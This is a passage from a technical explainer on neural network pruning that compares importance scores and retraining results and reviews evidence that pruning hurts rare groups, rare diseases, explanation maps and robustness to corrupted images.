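| Relevance | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | $h_2$ or $h_3$ |

The slope of the loss with respect to the sum inside the sigmoid is −(1 − 0.971), or −0.029. Each Taylor score in the table is the size of this slope multiplied by the unit's weight and activation. The score for $h_1$ is far too low, since removing that unit would raise the loss by 0.94. The score for $h_3$ is exactly right. Removing $h_3$ changes no output on any car image, so the network would give the same answers with the same confidence in a test on car images.

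Now suppose a pedestrian produces the activations (0.5, 0.1, 2). The full network computes σ(1 − 0.1 − 4) = σ(−3.1) and gives a car probability of 0.04. Without $h_3$, it computes σ(0.9), or 0.71, and misclassifies the pedestrian as a car. Magnitude pruning would have removed $h_2$ instead, which barely changes the probability (0.05).

Magnitude pruning keeps $h_3$ only because the weight happens to be large, so keeping it doesn't make the method safer. If the weight were −0.5 and the unit responded four times as strongly, the network would give the same answers, but magnitude pruning would remove $h_3$ first.

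Adding enough pedestrians to the scoring set can keep $h_3$ from being removed first under the Taylor criterion. If this pedestrian is one scoring image in ten, labelled "not a car", the average Taylor score of $h_3$ rises to 0.017, just above the 0.014 of $h_2$, so $h_2$ is removed first. With one pedestrian in twenty, $h_3$ scores only 0.009 and is again removed first. Under the relevance criterion, adding pedestrians makes no difference in this network, because $h_3$ never contributes positively to "car". $h_3$ would receive relevance if the network had a separate "person" output to which it contributed positively.

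A score based on data constrains the pruned network's behaviour only on inputs like those in the scoring set. The example shows that this can cause a dangerous mistake, but not how often. In a real network, a unit that responds to upright figures may also respond to door frames or lamp posts, and many photographs of cars have people in them. Such a unit would therefore rarely have an activation of exactly zero on every image in the scoring set.

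### How well do the scores predict the effect of a removal?

Researchers can check a score by removing each unit in turn, measuring how much the loss changes, and comparing the ranking by loss change with the ranking by score. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) did this for networks they had retrained on birds or flowers before pruning, which is task-guided pruning for a new task, and for AlexNet on ImageNet, which is general pruning. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) repeated the check on newer ImageNet networks.

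| Network and data | Ranking | Weight magnitude | Mean activation | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds (2016) | Within layers | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, flowers (2016) | Within layers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet (2016) | Within layers | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet (2019) | Across layers | 0.59 | Not tested | 0.97 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet (2019) | Across layers | 0.81 | Not tested | 0.999 |
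| DenseNet-201, ImageNet (2019) | Across layers | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.93 |

The Taylor score was ahead in every row, but on AlexNet with ImageNet its lead over weight magnitude was negligible. The later version of the score squares the product of gradient and weight instead of taking its absolute value. Where in the network the score is computed also matters. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's activations. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, computing the score before this step instead of after it reduced the correlation from 0.92 to 0.30.

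These correlations describe the removal of one unit at a time, whereas pruning removes hundreds or thousands. Suppose two filters detect the same edge. Removing either one has little effect, so both score low, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect that edge. Scores therefore go out of date as pruning proceeds. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in one step, the error after retraining was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they recomputed the scores between smaller cuts.

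The same kind of check applies to methods that deliberately remove harmful units. In 2016 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues found many filters whose removal lowered the loss. They compared pruning by the actual signed change in loss, which removes such filters first, with pruning by the size of the change, which first removes the filters that affect the loss least in either direction. The signed ranking gave lower accuracy because the large changes, though each helped on its own, added up and made the network unstable. CAP'NN and NuWa have nevertheless raised accuracy by removing harmful neurons, so the idea can work when the task covers only a few classes.

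All these measurements also used images from the same collections as the scoring sets. A correlation of 0.97 means the score predicts the average change in loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the car example, the Taylor score would correctly rank $h_3$ last on car images, and testing more car images would confirm that ranking.

### How much does the choice of scoring images matter?

Even two scoring sets drawn from the same source can produce different rankings. Yeom and colleagues measured this on artificial data, using networks that assigned points in a plane to one of two or four classes. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. They drew 50 scoring sets of ten points per class and compared the 250 neurons each score ranked most important.

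Two scoring sets agreed on only 46% to 51% of these neurons on average with the Taylor score, compared with 93% to 94% with relevance. Agreement under the Taylor score rose to 83% to 92% for the 250 least important neurons, so the choice of scoring points mainly affected which neurons ranked highest. Yeom and colleagues attribute the Taylor score's inconsistency to the way these networks set negative activations to zero. The gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so slightly different points can produce very different scores.

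The researchers then removed a third of the neurons without retraining. Larger scoring sets improved both scores, but the Taylor score with 200 points per class still preserved less accuracy than relevance. With only five points per class, relevance also preserved more accuracy than weight magnitude. The data were points in a plane, where a few examples can cover most of the inputs the network will receive, but ten photographs of cars cover far less of the variation in real traffic.

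Pruning by relevance and pruning by weight magnitude preserved similar accuracy on the training data but removed largely different neurons. Between 0.2% and 10% of the first 250 neurons chosen for removal were the same under both criteria, compared with about 8% for two random selections. Networks that perform equally well on test data can therefore have lost different neurons, so their equal accuracy gives little reason to expect the same answers on unfamiliar inputs.

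### Random removal and retraining

*Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* showed that the choice of score matters less if engineers retrain the network. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, starting near the output, and retrained it on images of 52 ImageNet classes after each layer and again at the end. The original network was right on 74% of test images from these classes, and an unpruned network trained only on these classes reached 87%. The table gives the accuracy after pruning and retraining for several scores.

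| Score | 25% of filters removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 85.9% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| Weight magnitude | 86.7% | 82.3% | 72.9% |
| Mean activation | 86.6% | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| Gradient on the 52 classes | 85.7% | 79.5% | 65.5% |

Random removal stayed within one percentage point of the best removal score until the pruning ratio reached 75%. The only score computed specifically for the 52 classes did worse than random removal at every ratio. That score used only the size of the gradient, whereas a Taylor score multiplies the gradient by the activation or weight, so the result isn't direct evidence against Taylor scores.

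Retraining seems to work by changing the remaining filters rather than by adjusting how the network combines them. In a general-pruning experiment with all 1,000 classes, Mittal and colleagues reached 67% accuracy when they retrained every layer, but only 8% when they retrained just the fully connected ones. A VGG-16 trained from scratch with half the usual number of filters reached 61.9%, so inheriting weights helped, even though it hardly mattered which ones were kept.

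But retraining can only teach the network to handle situations that appear in the retraining images. If pruning has removed $h_3$ in the car example, retraining on car images won't teach the other units to respond to upright figures. The 52-class test measured accuracy on ordinary images of the kept classes, so it doesn't show whether random and score-based pruning are equally safe on other inputs.

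The largest later study of this question used general pruning. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 networks to test whether a low loss right after pruning predicts high accuracy after retraining. They removed many random combinations of filters from each network, usually half of the filters in each layer. They then calculated the Kendall correlation between loss and accuracy, which is the share of pairs of pruned networks that have the same order on both measures minus the share that have opposite orders. If a low loss reliably led to high accuracy, the correlation would be close to −1.

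The correlation between loss after pruning and accuracy after retraining was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In the VGG-19 experiment, 71% of the random combinations ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss after pruning. The share was 25% for ResNet-56 and 37% for ResNet-18, so for those two networks choosing by loss still gave better odds than choosing at random. Lower loss did go with higher accuracy in a tiny network for handwritten digits, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.76 when the researchers removed a fifth of one layer. The relationship weakened as they removed more or made the task harder. A Taylor score can therefore predict the immediate damage from pruning very well and still be a poor guide to the accuracy of the retrained network.

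Other results suggest that the choice of score still matters somewhat after retraining. *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (2021) compared its ranking with the reverse ranking and found a difference of about one percentage point after retraining. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared several scores, including weight magnitude and a Taylor score, and concluded that they matter less when one samples many randomly pruned networks. In the 2022 paper, extending retraining from 25 to 100 passes reduced the error of a pruned ResNet-50 by 0.75 percentage points, about as much as the difference between opposite rankings in the 2021 paper.

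Yeom and colleagues found larger differences when they adapted ResNet-50 to Event 8, a small image benchmark, and removed 55% of the network's filters. After retraining, the network pruned by relevance classified 94.2% of test images correctly, compared with 88.3% for weight magnitude and 87.6% for the Taylor score. The differences were smaller for VGG-16 on the same benchmark, where accuracy was 93.3% with relevance, 90.2% with weight magnitude and 91.8% with the Taylor score.

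When a network is pruned very heavily, removing parts by a poor score can be worse than removing them at random. Qian and colleagues report this for scores based on weight magnitude or activations when they kept only a quarter of a network's width on ImageNet. In another of their tests, on CIFAR-100 with 3% of a layer's width left, a score that combines weights and activations came first with 69.0%, slightly ahead of their own method at 68.4%. Both tests used general pruning, and they don't establish which score is best for small networks.

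Without retraining, a network cannot recover from a poor choice of what to remove. Feng and colleagues accept that scores based on the change in loss remain useful in this case, and cite language-model methods in which these scores outperform weight magnitude. Yeom and colleagues likewise report that relevance has the clearest advantage when there is too little data for retraining. Kaplan and Bulbul's goal-driven pruning also does not retrain, so the behaviour of its pruned networks depends entirely on the original weights and on which neurons it keeps based on their scores.

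## Can average accuracy hide losses on rare or difficult images?

Suppose that a test set contains 10,000 images and that 100 of them are safety-relevant. If a pruned network newly fails on 50 of those 100 and answers everything else as before, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The overall change is the average of the changes in each group *g*, weighted by the group's share $w_g$ of the test set:

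$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta_g = 0.01 \times (-50) + 0.99 \times 0 = -0.5$$

If the pruned network also corrects 50 mistakes among the other 9,900 images, overall accuracy doesn't change. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech recognition, where a first round of pruning slightly lowered a model's average word error rate, but the group of speakers with the highest error rate did worse than before.

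For image classifiers, most of the evidence on hidden losses comes from general pruning.

### Comparing groups of thirty networks

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, released in 2019 and revised in 2021, was the first detailed search for such losses. Its largest experiment pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The researchers gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and a removed weight could return if later training made it larger. They trained 30 networks from different random starting weights at each pruning ratio, and another 30 without pruning. They needed this many because even two networks trained in the same way disagree on some images.

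For each class, the researchers subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then used Welch's t-test, at a 5% significance level, to check whether pruning changed these differences by more than chance would explain. A class whose accuracy falls four points when overall accuracy also falls four points therefore doesn't count as changed.

They also looked for individual images that pruning affects. An image is a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. The definition doesn't use the correct label, so an image also counts if pruning changed the answer from wrong to right.

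| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes changed significantly, of 1,000 | Exemplars, of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
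| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At a pruning ratio of 90%, accuracy fell by four points on average, but 637 classes fared significantly better or worse than that. The average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in fewer classes than the benefits.

The last three rows are for quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters them, but this row shows 58 changed classes and 2,019 exemplars. A test with a 5% significance level should flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The 16-bit row is therefore a rough measure of how much two groups of equally good networks differ. Removing 30% of the weights gave similar counts, so the evidence for unequal damage begins at 50% removal.

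Quantization did less uneven damage than pruning for a similar saving in storage. Using 8-bit weights, which take a quarter of the space of the usual 32-bit ones, changed 119 or 144 classes. Removing 70% of the weights changed 372 classes.

The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10. No more than two of its ten classes changed significantly at any pruning ratio, and only 2.2% of the test images were exemplars at 90% pruning. The researchers suspect that the pruned networks still had enough weights for such a simple task.

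### Are the affected images worth worrying about?

To find out what the exemplars have in common, the researchers asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images. The volunteers didn't know which ones were exemplars.

| Property of the image | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, so that more than one label may fit | 59.2% | 39.5% |
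| Requires telling very similar classes apart | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract picture, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blurred, overlaid with text or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

These results make the exemplars harder to interpret. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, a network that changes its answer from one to the other hasn't become less reliable. If the label is wrong, a changed answer may be an improvement. The count of 5,136 therefore overstates the number of images on which pruning made the network worse.

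But poor labels can't explain every exemplar, because unpruned networks gave the labelled answer on 40% of those found at a pruning ratio of 90%. Pruning therefore put many correct answers at risk. Accuracy on the other images was 81%. Part of this gap is expected, because exemplars are defined by disagreement between networks, and networks rarely disagree on easy images. *As easy as PIE* (2025) found that pruning language models reduced accuracy far more on exemplars than on the whole test set, but the same caution applies.

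Whether confusing similar classes matters depends on the task. Confusing two species of crab is harmless in most applications, but confusing a benign mole with melanoma can cause harm.

### Harder photographs and corrupted images

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* also tested the ImageNet networks on two collections of difficult images. One of them, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because networks tend to get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% without pruning to 0.36% with 90% of the weights removed. That is a relative loss of 60%, but only a drop from about 67 correct answers to 27. Neither network would be usable on such photographs, so this result is weak evidence of how much pruning harms accuracy in practice.

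ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and noise to ordinary test images. The table shows some results for the same pruning ratio.

| Images | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with 90% of weights removed | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 | 5% |
| Brightness changed | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 | 8% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 50.4% | 5.9 | 10% |
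| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 32.9% | 12.6 | 28% |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 30.8% | 13.0 | 30% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 | 40% |

The paper reports relative losses and concludes that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. For the three kinds of noise, this holds whether losses are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. For the nine other corruptions in its detailed results, the pruned networks lost between 4.0 and 6.0 points, only slightly more than on ordinary images. The relative losses look larger mainly because accuracy on the corrupted images was lower before pruning. At least for this network and pruning method, a camera that produces noisy images at night would be a greater concern than one that operates in fog.

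### Rare groups within a class

A network can keep its average accuracy on a class while getting worse on a small group within it. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues studied this in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise whether a person has blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%.

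Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. Among people without blond hair, the share wrongly classified as blond rose by half for men and by 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare attributes to preserve the average.

Their other figures are less clear-cut. Applying the relative changes they report to the original error rates gives the following results:

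| Error | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called blond by mistake | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond but missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The second row covers blond men, the rare group. Pruning made the network miss another 5 in every 100 of them, compared with another 8 in every 100 blond women. Before pruning, the network had 95% accuracy but already missed almost two-thirds of blond men, so preserving its behaviour would not have made it reliable for this group.

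### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical image collections are a harder test because some diseases appear in thousands of images and others in fewer than a hundred. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023), Holste, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on two chest X-ray collections and then removed the smallest weights without retraining. They measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks images with a disease above images without it.

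Average performance across all diseases didn't drop significantly until pruning had removed 60% to 65% of the weights. Performance on rare diseases declined sooner. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the pruning ratio at which its average precision had fallen by a fifth was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. Performance declined in similar ways for diseases that often occur together. For example, the decline for pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs) was more similar to the decline for emphysema than the difference in their frequencies would predict.

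Holste and colleagues adapted the idea of exemplars to X-rays, which can show several diseases at once. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among exemplars as among other images. Six radiologists examined 240 X-rays and fully agreed with the labels on 55% of the exemplars and 57.5% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so wrong labels seem less likely to explain the exemplars here than on ImageNet, although the sample was small.

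In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) asked whether this pattern depends on the pruning method. They used one of the X-ray collections and a collection of skin-lesion images. The training X-rays included 44,625 without any finding and only 88 with pneumomediastinum. The skin images included 10,944 of ordinary moles and 203 of dermatofibromas, a benign growth. They pruned two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, removing up to 95% of the weights.

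The study tested four general pruning methods. One removes the smallest weights, and another removes random weights. SNIP ranks individual weights by a first-order Taylor score, and GraSP tries to keep the weights that help the network continue to learn. With every method, rarer classes tended to lose a fifth of their average precision at lower pruning ratios than common classes did, and they tended to lose more by 95% pruning. Some individual classes were exceptions. The evidence on the rarest classes is also thin, since the smallest class in the X-ray test set has 55 images and the researchers repeated each experiment only three times.

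SNIP preserved the most performance overall, but the comparison isn't fair because Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP and GraSP networks on the medical images after pruning. They pruned the other networks after training and didn't retrain them, a difference they acknowledge. SNIP's advantage may therefore come from the later training rather than from its importance score. Even so, magnitude pruning did slightly better than SNIP on X-rays with ResNet-50 until its performance collapsed at high pruning ratios.

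### Can doctors still trust the explanations?

Khalid and colleagues also examined Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions that influenced a network's answer. It multiplies each channel's activations by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. Doctors can use these maps to check whether a network based its answer on the lesion or on something irrelevant.

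The researchers measured how much the most strongly highlighted fifth of the pixels overlapped before and after pruning. They also covered the highlighted regions step by step and measured how much the network's confidence fell, since covering a region that contributed to the answer should reduce confidence. Both measures depended mainly on the pruning method and did not differ consistently between rare and common diseases. A test on common diseases could therefore reveal a general failure of the heat maps, but it would miss a loss of accuracy on rare ones.

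Their analysis of the networks suggests why some maps failed. The table shows the share of near-zero values in the ResNet-50 layer that Grad-CAM uses, after pruning 95% of the network's weights.

| Method | Trained after pruning | Near-zero gradients, X-rays | Near-zero gradients, skin images | Near-zero activations, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 29.2% | 27.8% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | Yes | 30.0% | 36.8% | 48.7% |
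| GraSP | Yes | 76.3% | 77.5% | 55.7% |
| Weight magnitude | No | 100% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Random | No | 96.5% | 96.2% | 32.1% |

After magnitude pruning, almost all the channels were still active, but small changes in them had practically no effect on the class score. Grad-CAM multiplies the activations by these near-zero gradients, so its maps became faint or diffuse. The collapse was worst for the two methods without later training, so it is hard to separate the effect of the pruning score from that of training. However, *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that Grad-CAM's performance on ResNets stayed consistent even at high pruning ratios.

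### Why pruning affects groups unequally

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. They define a group's excessive loss *R*(*a*) as the amount by which pruning raises the average loss on images of group *a*. If *d* is the size of the total change in the weights, then

$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a \rVert\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a d^2 + O(d^3).$$

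Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss before pruning, and $\lambda_a$ is the largest eigenvalue of that loss's matrix of second derivatives, which measures its greatest curvature. The last term covers higher-order effects, which are small if *d* is small. Pruning changes the weights in the same way for every group, but the loss can increase more for a group whose loss is steep or sharply curved.

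Rare groups tend to have steeper losses because the gradients average about zero at the end of training. With two groups, this means the gradients roughly cancel when each is weighted by its group's share of the data. If the common group makes up 90% of the data and the rare group 10%, the rare group's gradient is about nine times as large as the common group's.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
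| Share of training images | 90% | 10% |
| Size of gradient | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Greatest curvature | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient term | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Curvature term | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Upper limit on the added loss, ignoring higher-order effects | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The gradients of the two groups also point in opposite directions. If pruning changes the weights in the direction that is worst for the rare group, the gradient terms raise its loss by 0.18 and lower the common group's loss by 0.02. The average effect is 0.1 × 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0. The average loss therefore reflects only the smaller effects of curvature. A change in the opposite direction would help the rare group, so the argument shows that rare groups are more sensitive to pruning, but not that pruning always harms them.

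Curvature depends partly on how close a group's images are to the boundary between classes. For a network with two classes, Tran and colleagues derive a limit on curvature that contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at the boundary, where *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. Another part of the limit grows with the network's error. Difficult images can therefore be vulnerable even when they aren't rare.

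Tran and colleagues tested these ideas on ResNet-18 networks that classified photographs of faces into five ethnic groups. As they removed more of the smallest weights, accuracy stayed steady and then rose for the largest group (42% of the images), but fell sharply for the smallest (7%). In another experiment, they repeated one group's images up to 20 times in the training data. The gradient was larger for men than for women at first, but became smaller once the men's images were repeated enough times. This experiment supports the link between group size and gradient more directly than a correlation would.

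The proof that smaller groups have larger gradients covers only two groups. With three or more, a small group's gradient can be small while the other groups' gradients cancel each other out. The limit on the loss is also most informative for small changes in the weights, so it is less informative when pruning removes 90% of them.

### How much depends on the way engineers prune?

Some of the unequal damage may be avoidable. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used CelebA, but they ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, and trained for longer. Their ResNet-18 networks predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once. Average accuracy was 91.3% with 95% of the weights removed and 90.4% without pruning.

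Their main measure of bias compares predictions with the correct labels. If men make up 70% of the people with an attribute but 80% of those the network labels as having it, the bias amplification is 0.10. Bias amplification didn't increase significantly at pruning ratios of 90% to 95%, but it did for some groups between 95% and 99.5%. Good overall training can prevent the problem until pruning ratios are higher.

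*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) found that most of the unequal damage from pruning was avoidable in small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. It came from pruning every layer by the same share, which left too few weights in the first layer. Pruning itself still had a smaller effect, and these networks processed tables of data instead of images. The paper also cites a proof by Good and colleagues that pruning can affect the accuracy of different classes unequally even when every class has the same number of training images.

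### Rare cases in a class that the network keeps

All these image studies used general pruning, so they don't measure what happens when engineers prune for a few chosen classes. Class-subset pruning could avoid some of the losses, because a network that only distinguishes pedestrians from cars doesn't need most of the fine distinctions common among the ImageNet exemplars. The small effect on CIFAR-10 also suggests that more weights can be removed without much loss when the task is simpler. But unusual pedestrians would still be rare, so pruning could still reduce accuracy on them.

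Suppose that one pedestrian photograph in 200 shows a wheelchair user. If CAP'NN, the firing-rate method by Hemmat and colleagues, draws its 200 scoring images of pedestrians at random, the chance that they include no wheelchair user is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

Including one wouldn't help much. A neuron that fires only for wheelchair users would have a firing rate of 0.005 for pedestrians, far below the initial threshold of 0.4, so the method would mark it for removal. Failing on every wheelchair user would lower accuracy on pedestrians by at most 0.5%, well within the 3% loss that the method allows for each class. The average for the class would hide this failure in the same way as the average for the test set of 10,000 images.

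The argument by Tran and colleagues suggests a similar risk if engineers retrain the network on the kept classes. Each group's share is then its share of the retraining images. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of these images, their gradient can be 199 times as large as that of everyone else combined. If they are missing from the images, retraining does not limit their gradient. Without retraining, the argument from group size doesn't apply because the original network has not reached a minimum for the narrower task, but the general limit on the added loss still applies.

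The drone experiment by Konyrbaev and colleagues, in which pruning favoured the classes with many training images, didn't measure rare groups within those classes.

Training a network on a narrower task may make it treat groups less equally, even before pruning. Iofinova and colleagues also trained unpruned networks to predict one CelebA attribute at a time. For "oval face", bias amplification with respect to gender was 0.15, compared with 0.04 for the network that learned all 40 attributes. The single-attribute network also labelled only about half the correct number of faces as oval, compared with 84% for the 40-attribute network. They trained the single-attribute networks for 20 passes through the data and the 40-attribute networks for 100, which may explain part of the difference.

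## Does a pruned network cope with corrupted and shifted images as well as the original?

Fog, motion blur and sensor noise can affect every image a camera takes, including images of common objects. Researchers disagree about how well pruned networks cope with them. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) found that pruned networks suffer disproportionately, and advises against pruning where unexpected shifts may occur. Mitra and colleagues found no general harm. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) presented pruned networks that did better on corrupted images than unpruned ones. All three groups used general pruning and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity.

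### Measuring the extra damage

A pruned network that makes more mistakes in fog may also make more mistakes in clear weather. Liebenwein and colleagues use two measures to tell whether corruption makes the damage from pruning worse. The first is prune potential, the largest pruning ratio at which the pruned network's error stays within a margin δ of the original's:

$$P(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \max_{c}\; 1 - \frac{\lVert c \rVert_0}{\lVert \theta \rVert_0} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\ell(y, f_{c\odot\hat\theta}(x)) - \ell(y, f_\theta(x))\bigr] \le \delta$$

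θ stands for the original weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the kind of images. The list *c* has a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed, $\hat\theta$ holds the weights after retraining, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the condition limits the increase in error rate. The researchers set δ to 0.5 percentage points. They searched only the networks that their pruning methods produced, not every possible *c*.

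The second measure, excess error, is the increase in a network's error from ordinary images $\mathcal{D}$ to shifted images $\mathcal{D}'$:

$$e(\theta, \mathcal{D}') = \mathrm{Err}(\theta, \mathcal{D}') - \mathrm{Err}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$$

Err is the share of images that the network gets wrong. Suppose the original network gets 7% of ordinary images and 25% of noisy ones wrong, and a pruned version gets 7.4% and 28% wrong. The pruned network passes the half-point test on ordinary images but fails it on noisy ones. Its excess error is 20.6 points, compared with 18 for the original, so noise adds 2.6 points to the damage from pruning. If the two excess errors were equal, a test on ordinary images would correctly predict the loss from pruning on noisy ones.

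Liebenwein and colleagues trained each network, removed a fixed share of its remaining weights or filters, and retrained it on the full original schedule. They repeated the pruning and retraining to reach higher pruning ratios. For both weights and filters, they compared a score based only on weight magnitude with one that also used activations on a small batch of images. They tested six kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, using corruptions of medium severity.

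### Averages and individual corruptions

The table gives the prune potential, as a share of all weights, when the researchers removed the smallest weights.

| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images, average over corruptions | Corrupted images, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
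| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| DenseNet-22, CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| WRN-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |

A prune potential of zero means that every pruned version was more than half a point worse than the original on that corruption. For ResNet-20, the prune potential was zero or close to zero for Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, but for JPEG compression it was close to its value for ordinary images. The average across corruptions can therefore be misleading. Three corruptions at 0% and twelve at 83% would average about 66%, although none of them is near that figure.

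The ImageNet experiment in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* also found the largest losses on noisy images. When Liebenwein and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-20's prune potential fell to zero at noise levels where people could still easily recognise the objects.

Prune potential doesn't show how large the loss is. Averaged over all corruptions, the excess error of pruned ResNet-20 networks was up to about 2 points higher than the original's after weight pruning, and up to about 3 points higher after filter pruning. The gap tended to grow with the pruning ratio. These average losses are modest, but they may include much larger losses on noisy images.

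Mitra and colleagues measured mean performance under corruption:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{CS}\sum_{c,\,s} A_{c,s}$$

Here $A_{c,s}$ is the accuracy on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and the sum covers all *C* corruptions and *S* severity levels. They reported a separate result for each severity level, averaged over the 15 corruptions. If pruning lowered accuracy by 5 points on each of three kinds of noise and changed nothing else, this average would fall by only one point. If accuracy also rose by 1.25 points on each of the other twelve corruptions, the average would not change.

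They tested pruning ratios from 10% to 70% in 10-point steps and ran each experiment three times. They removed weights from VGG-19 and ResNet-110, filters from VGG-16 and ResNet-110, and channels from VGG-19 and ResNet-164. Accuracy under corruption stayed similar to the original network's or rose slightly in every case except the channel-pruned ResNet-164, where accuracy began to fall at a ratio of about 60%. They write in their abstract that pruning substantially improves robustness to corruption, but the results better support their more cautious conclusion that they found no negative effect.

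The evidence for better calibration is somewhat stronger. On ordinary images, weight pruning reduced calibration error at every ratio tested. Filter pruning kept the error at or below the original network's level up to a ratio of 50%, and channel pruning did so up to 40% or 50%, after which the error did not rise substantially. On corrupted images, the pruned networks had similar or lower calibration error than the original at every level of severity. These figures don't separate the kinds of corruption either, so they can't show whether pruned networks become overconfident on noisy images in particular.

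### What does a pruning ratio of 70% remove?

The papers disagree partly because they tested different ranges of pruning ratios. Mitra and colleagues stopped at 70%. Liebenwein and colleagues found that when they removed weights, the average prune potential on corrupted images was 81% for VGG-16 and 78% for ResNet-110. So on many corruptions, these networks could lose 70% of their weights and stay within half a point of the original. The two papers' averages are compatible. The clearest conflict is over individual corruptions, which Mitra and colleagues didn't report separately.

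Diffenderfer and colleagues tested higher pruning ratios. One of their methods closely matches the weight pruning by Mitra and colleagues. It trains a network for 160 passes through the data, removes the smallest weights in one step, and trains the remaining weights for 40 more passes. Networks that lost between 50% and 95% of their weights this way were less accurate on corrupted images than unpruned networks, particularly at the higher ratios.

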